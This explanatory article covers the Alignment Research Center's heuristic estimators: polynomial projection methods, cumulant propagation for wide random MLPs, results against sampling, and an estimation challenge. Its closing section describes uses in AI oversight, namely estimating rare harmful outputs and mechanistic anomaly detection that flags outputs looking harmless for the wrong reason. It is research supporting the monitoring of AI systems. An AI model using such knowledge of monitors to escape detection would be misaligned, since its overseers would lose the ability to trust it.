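ARC's first results concern problems with random contexts and no parameters, so there is no structure to describe in π. One is to estimate the probability that a random direction in n dimensions lies on the positive side of all k random planes through the origin. This probability is the average of a product of k factors, one per plane, each equal to 1 if the direction is on the positive side of that plane and 0 otherwise.

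ARC's algorithm starts with the constant polynomial 1. For each plane in turn, it multiplies the polynomial by that plane's factor, then replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, where d is the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². After the last plane, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly. In 100 dimensions, competing with a million samples requires d = 3. The algorithm takes time of order k(log 1/ε)²/ε², while sampling takes kn/ε².

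The Alignment Research Center calls this a deduction–projection estimator because it alternates an exact step with a simplification. The simplification should discard only information that will barely affect the final average. Since the remaining factors come from a known distribution, one can calculate which components of the current function will affect that average most, and keep those.

The same approach works for the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random formula with three-variable clauses. The organisation reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling on both problems, up to logarithmic factors. It has released the details in working notes, not a finished paper. Its method for the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s compares less well with sampling.

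If the entries are 1 or −1, an estimator can match sampling without using the matrix. The permanent's n! products are uncorrelated, so their average has a mean square of 1/n!. For n = 20, always estimating this average as 0 gives a typical error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while averaging a million random products gives about 0.001. The same is true of the hafnians with random covariances, if sampling means drawing random pairings. Exact accuracy led to #P-hard merges on both of these problems.

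### Random neural networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete result. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) of width n alternates between multiplying a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function, the activation function, to each number. The paper's algorithm takes the weights of one randomly initialised MLP and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

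The method is a refined form of cumulant propagation, the estimator from 2022. It tracks the joint cumulants, up to some order K, of the numbers in each layer. Multiplying by the weights transforms the cumulants by an exact rule. For the activation function, the method uses a series of polynomials and drops the small terms.

The refinement handles each activation's covariance with itself. Two different activations in a layer of width n typically have a covariance of order 1/√n, so its higher powers become negligible in a wide network. An activation's covariance with itself does not shrink, and dropping its higher powers leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. The presumption of independence has a similar problem with a bit multiplied by itself. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the powers of each activation separately, and for odd K they also track one more total. When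 they removed these refinements, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

The table gives the main results for the fastest versions. For the measured networks, "better" means a lower mean squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Network | Activation function | Compared with sampling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed depth, large width n | Polynomial | Faster by a factor of order n | Proved |
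| Width 256, 2 hidden layers | ReLU | About 1,000 times better | Measured |
| Width 256, 4 hidden layers | ReLU | About 10 to 100 times better | Measured |
| Width 256, 8 hidden layers | ReLU | Worse once K reaches 4 | Measured |

The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, while the measurements use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Wu and colleagues believe that the proof extends to ReLU. The theorem also requires ε to be at most of order 1/n and no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. It bounds the average error over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network.

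The operation count excludes redundant operations that a better program could avoid. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that in practice the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling.

Depth is the main weakness of these estimators. ARC and the platform AIcrowd are running the White-Box Estimation Challenge on random networks, partly to find better methods for deep ones. Entrants may use sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks had 32 layers in the first phase and have 16 wider layers in the second. There is no final ranking yet, because the deadline for entries is 17 October 2026.

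Two entries show that the categories are hard to separate. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than a sampling reference, where the score combines error and the amount of computation. The method runs every network on the same fixed inputs, chosen so that averaging over them is exact for polynomials of degree up to 5. The inputs are not random, but the method still treats them as representative of all other inputs, which is proven only for those polynomials.

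*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) gives a weight of 0.75 to a propagation estimate and 0.25 to a sampled one, and reports an error 24.85 per cent below its baseline. Those weights are the best choice if the two estimates have uncorrelated errors and the sampled one has three times the mean squared error of the other. The combination then has a mean squared error 25 per cent below that of the propagation estimate alone. A sampled estimate can evidently still reduce the error at this depth.

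Trained networks are harder because training can make high-order cumulants large. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no complete algorithm, on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer of weights. π is useful here because it supplies facts about the trained weights that G can't compute within its time limit.

### What happens to the earlier properties

An error bound has consequences for linearity, respect for proofs and unpredictable errors, although ARC does not mention these properties when it states the principle.

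This comparison gives an approximate form of accuracy. Let c be the random expression, and let V be the average variance in the second condition. The mean squared error is at most ε²V, so adding a multiple of any predictor X, including the estimate itself, can reduce it by at most ε²V. This bound holds for every predictor at once, and G never has to merge estimates made from different arguments. But errors may be predictable within that limit, and the guarantee still depends on a distribution, now that of c.

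G no longer has to respect proofs. It receives one helpful explanation, π, with no misleading ones added, and ARC does not require that G be able to check π. For example, if someone tries many random settings of θ and keeps the one whose average is furthest from what its structure suggests, the explanation can only be an assertion that θ is an unlucky choice, which G has to trust. ARC also considers a version with checkable explanations, but that version would allow G to run longer by a factor of the length of θ.

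A designer can still make an estimator obey proved bounds. If Y cannot be negative, replacing a negative estimate with 0 always brings it closer to Y, so the estimator still matches sampling. The same change made the regression merge for permanents lose its 1-accuracy. It usually breaks linearity too, but the principle does not require linearity either, since each architecture may have its own unrelated estimator. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues does keep some linearity, because its last step multiplies estimated averages by the final weights. Its estimate for the sum of two outputs is therefore the sum of its estimates for each.

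### Uses in neural networks

ARC's work describes two uses for heuristic estimators in neural networks.

A harmful output may be too rare to appear in any test and yet become common when the inputs change. ARC imagines a harmful event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the event would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. Estimating rare behaviour this way needs the presumption of independence, with corrections for known correlations, and estimates that are never negative. It also needs more accuracy than the matching sampling principle guarantees. For an event of probability p, the principle allows an error of about ε√p. When p is below ε², this error is larger than p, so an estimate of 0 would satisfy the principle.

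Estimators have done better than that minimum in experiments. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of a random network with four hidden layers exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities a hundred times below 1/5,695, their relative error was under 30 per cent, while sampling would typically be off by about ten times the probability. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) also describes tests on one- to four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models.

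Mechanistic anomaly detection would start from an explanation of why a network's outputs normally look harmless, and flag any input on which the output looks harmless for some other reason. For example, a camera's image of a diamond in a vault can look normal because the diamond is there, or because a thief has tampered with the camera. An estimator for this purpose must base its answer only on the explanation it is given, and irrelevant arguments must not change that answer. A small average error is not enough, because an estimate can be right without identifying the reason. According to the Alignment Research Center's overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.
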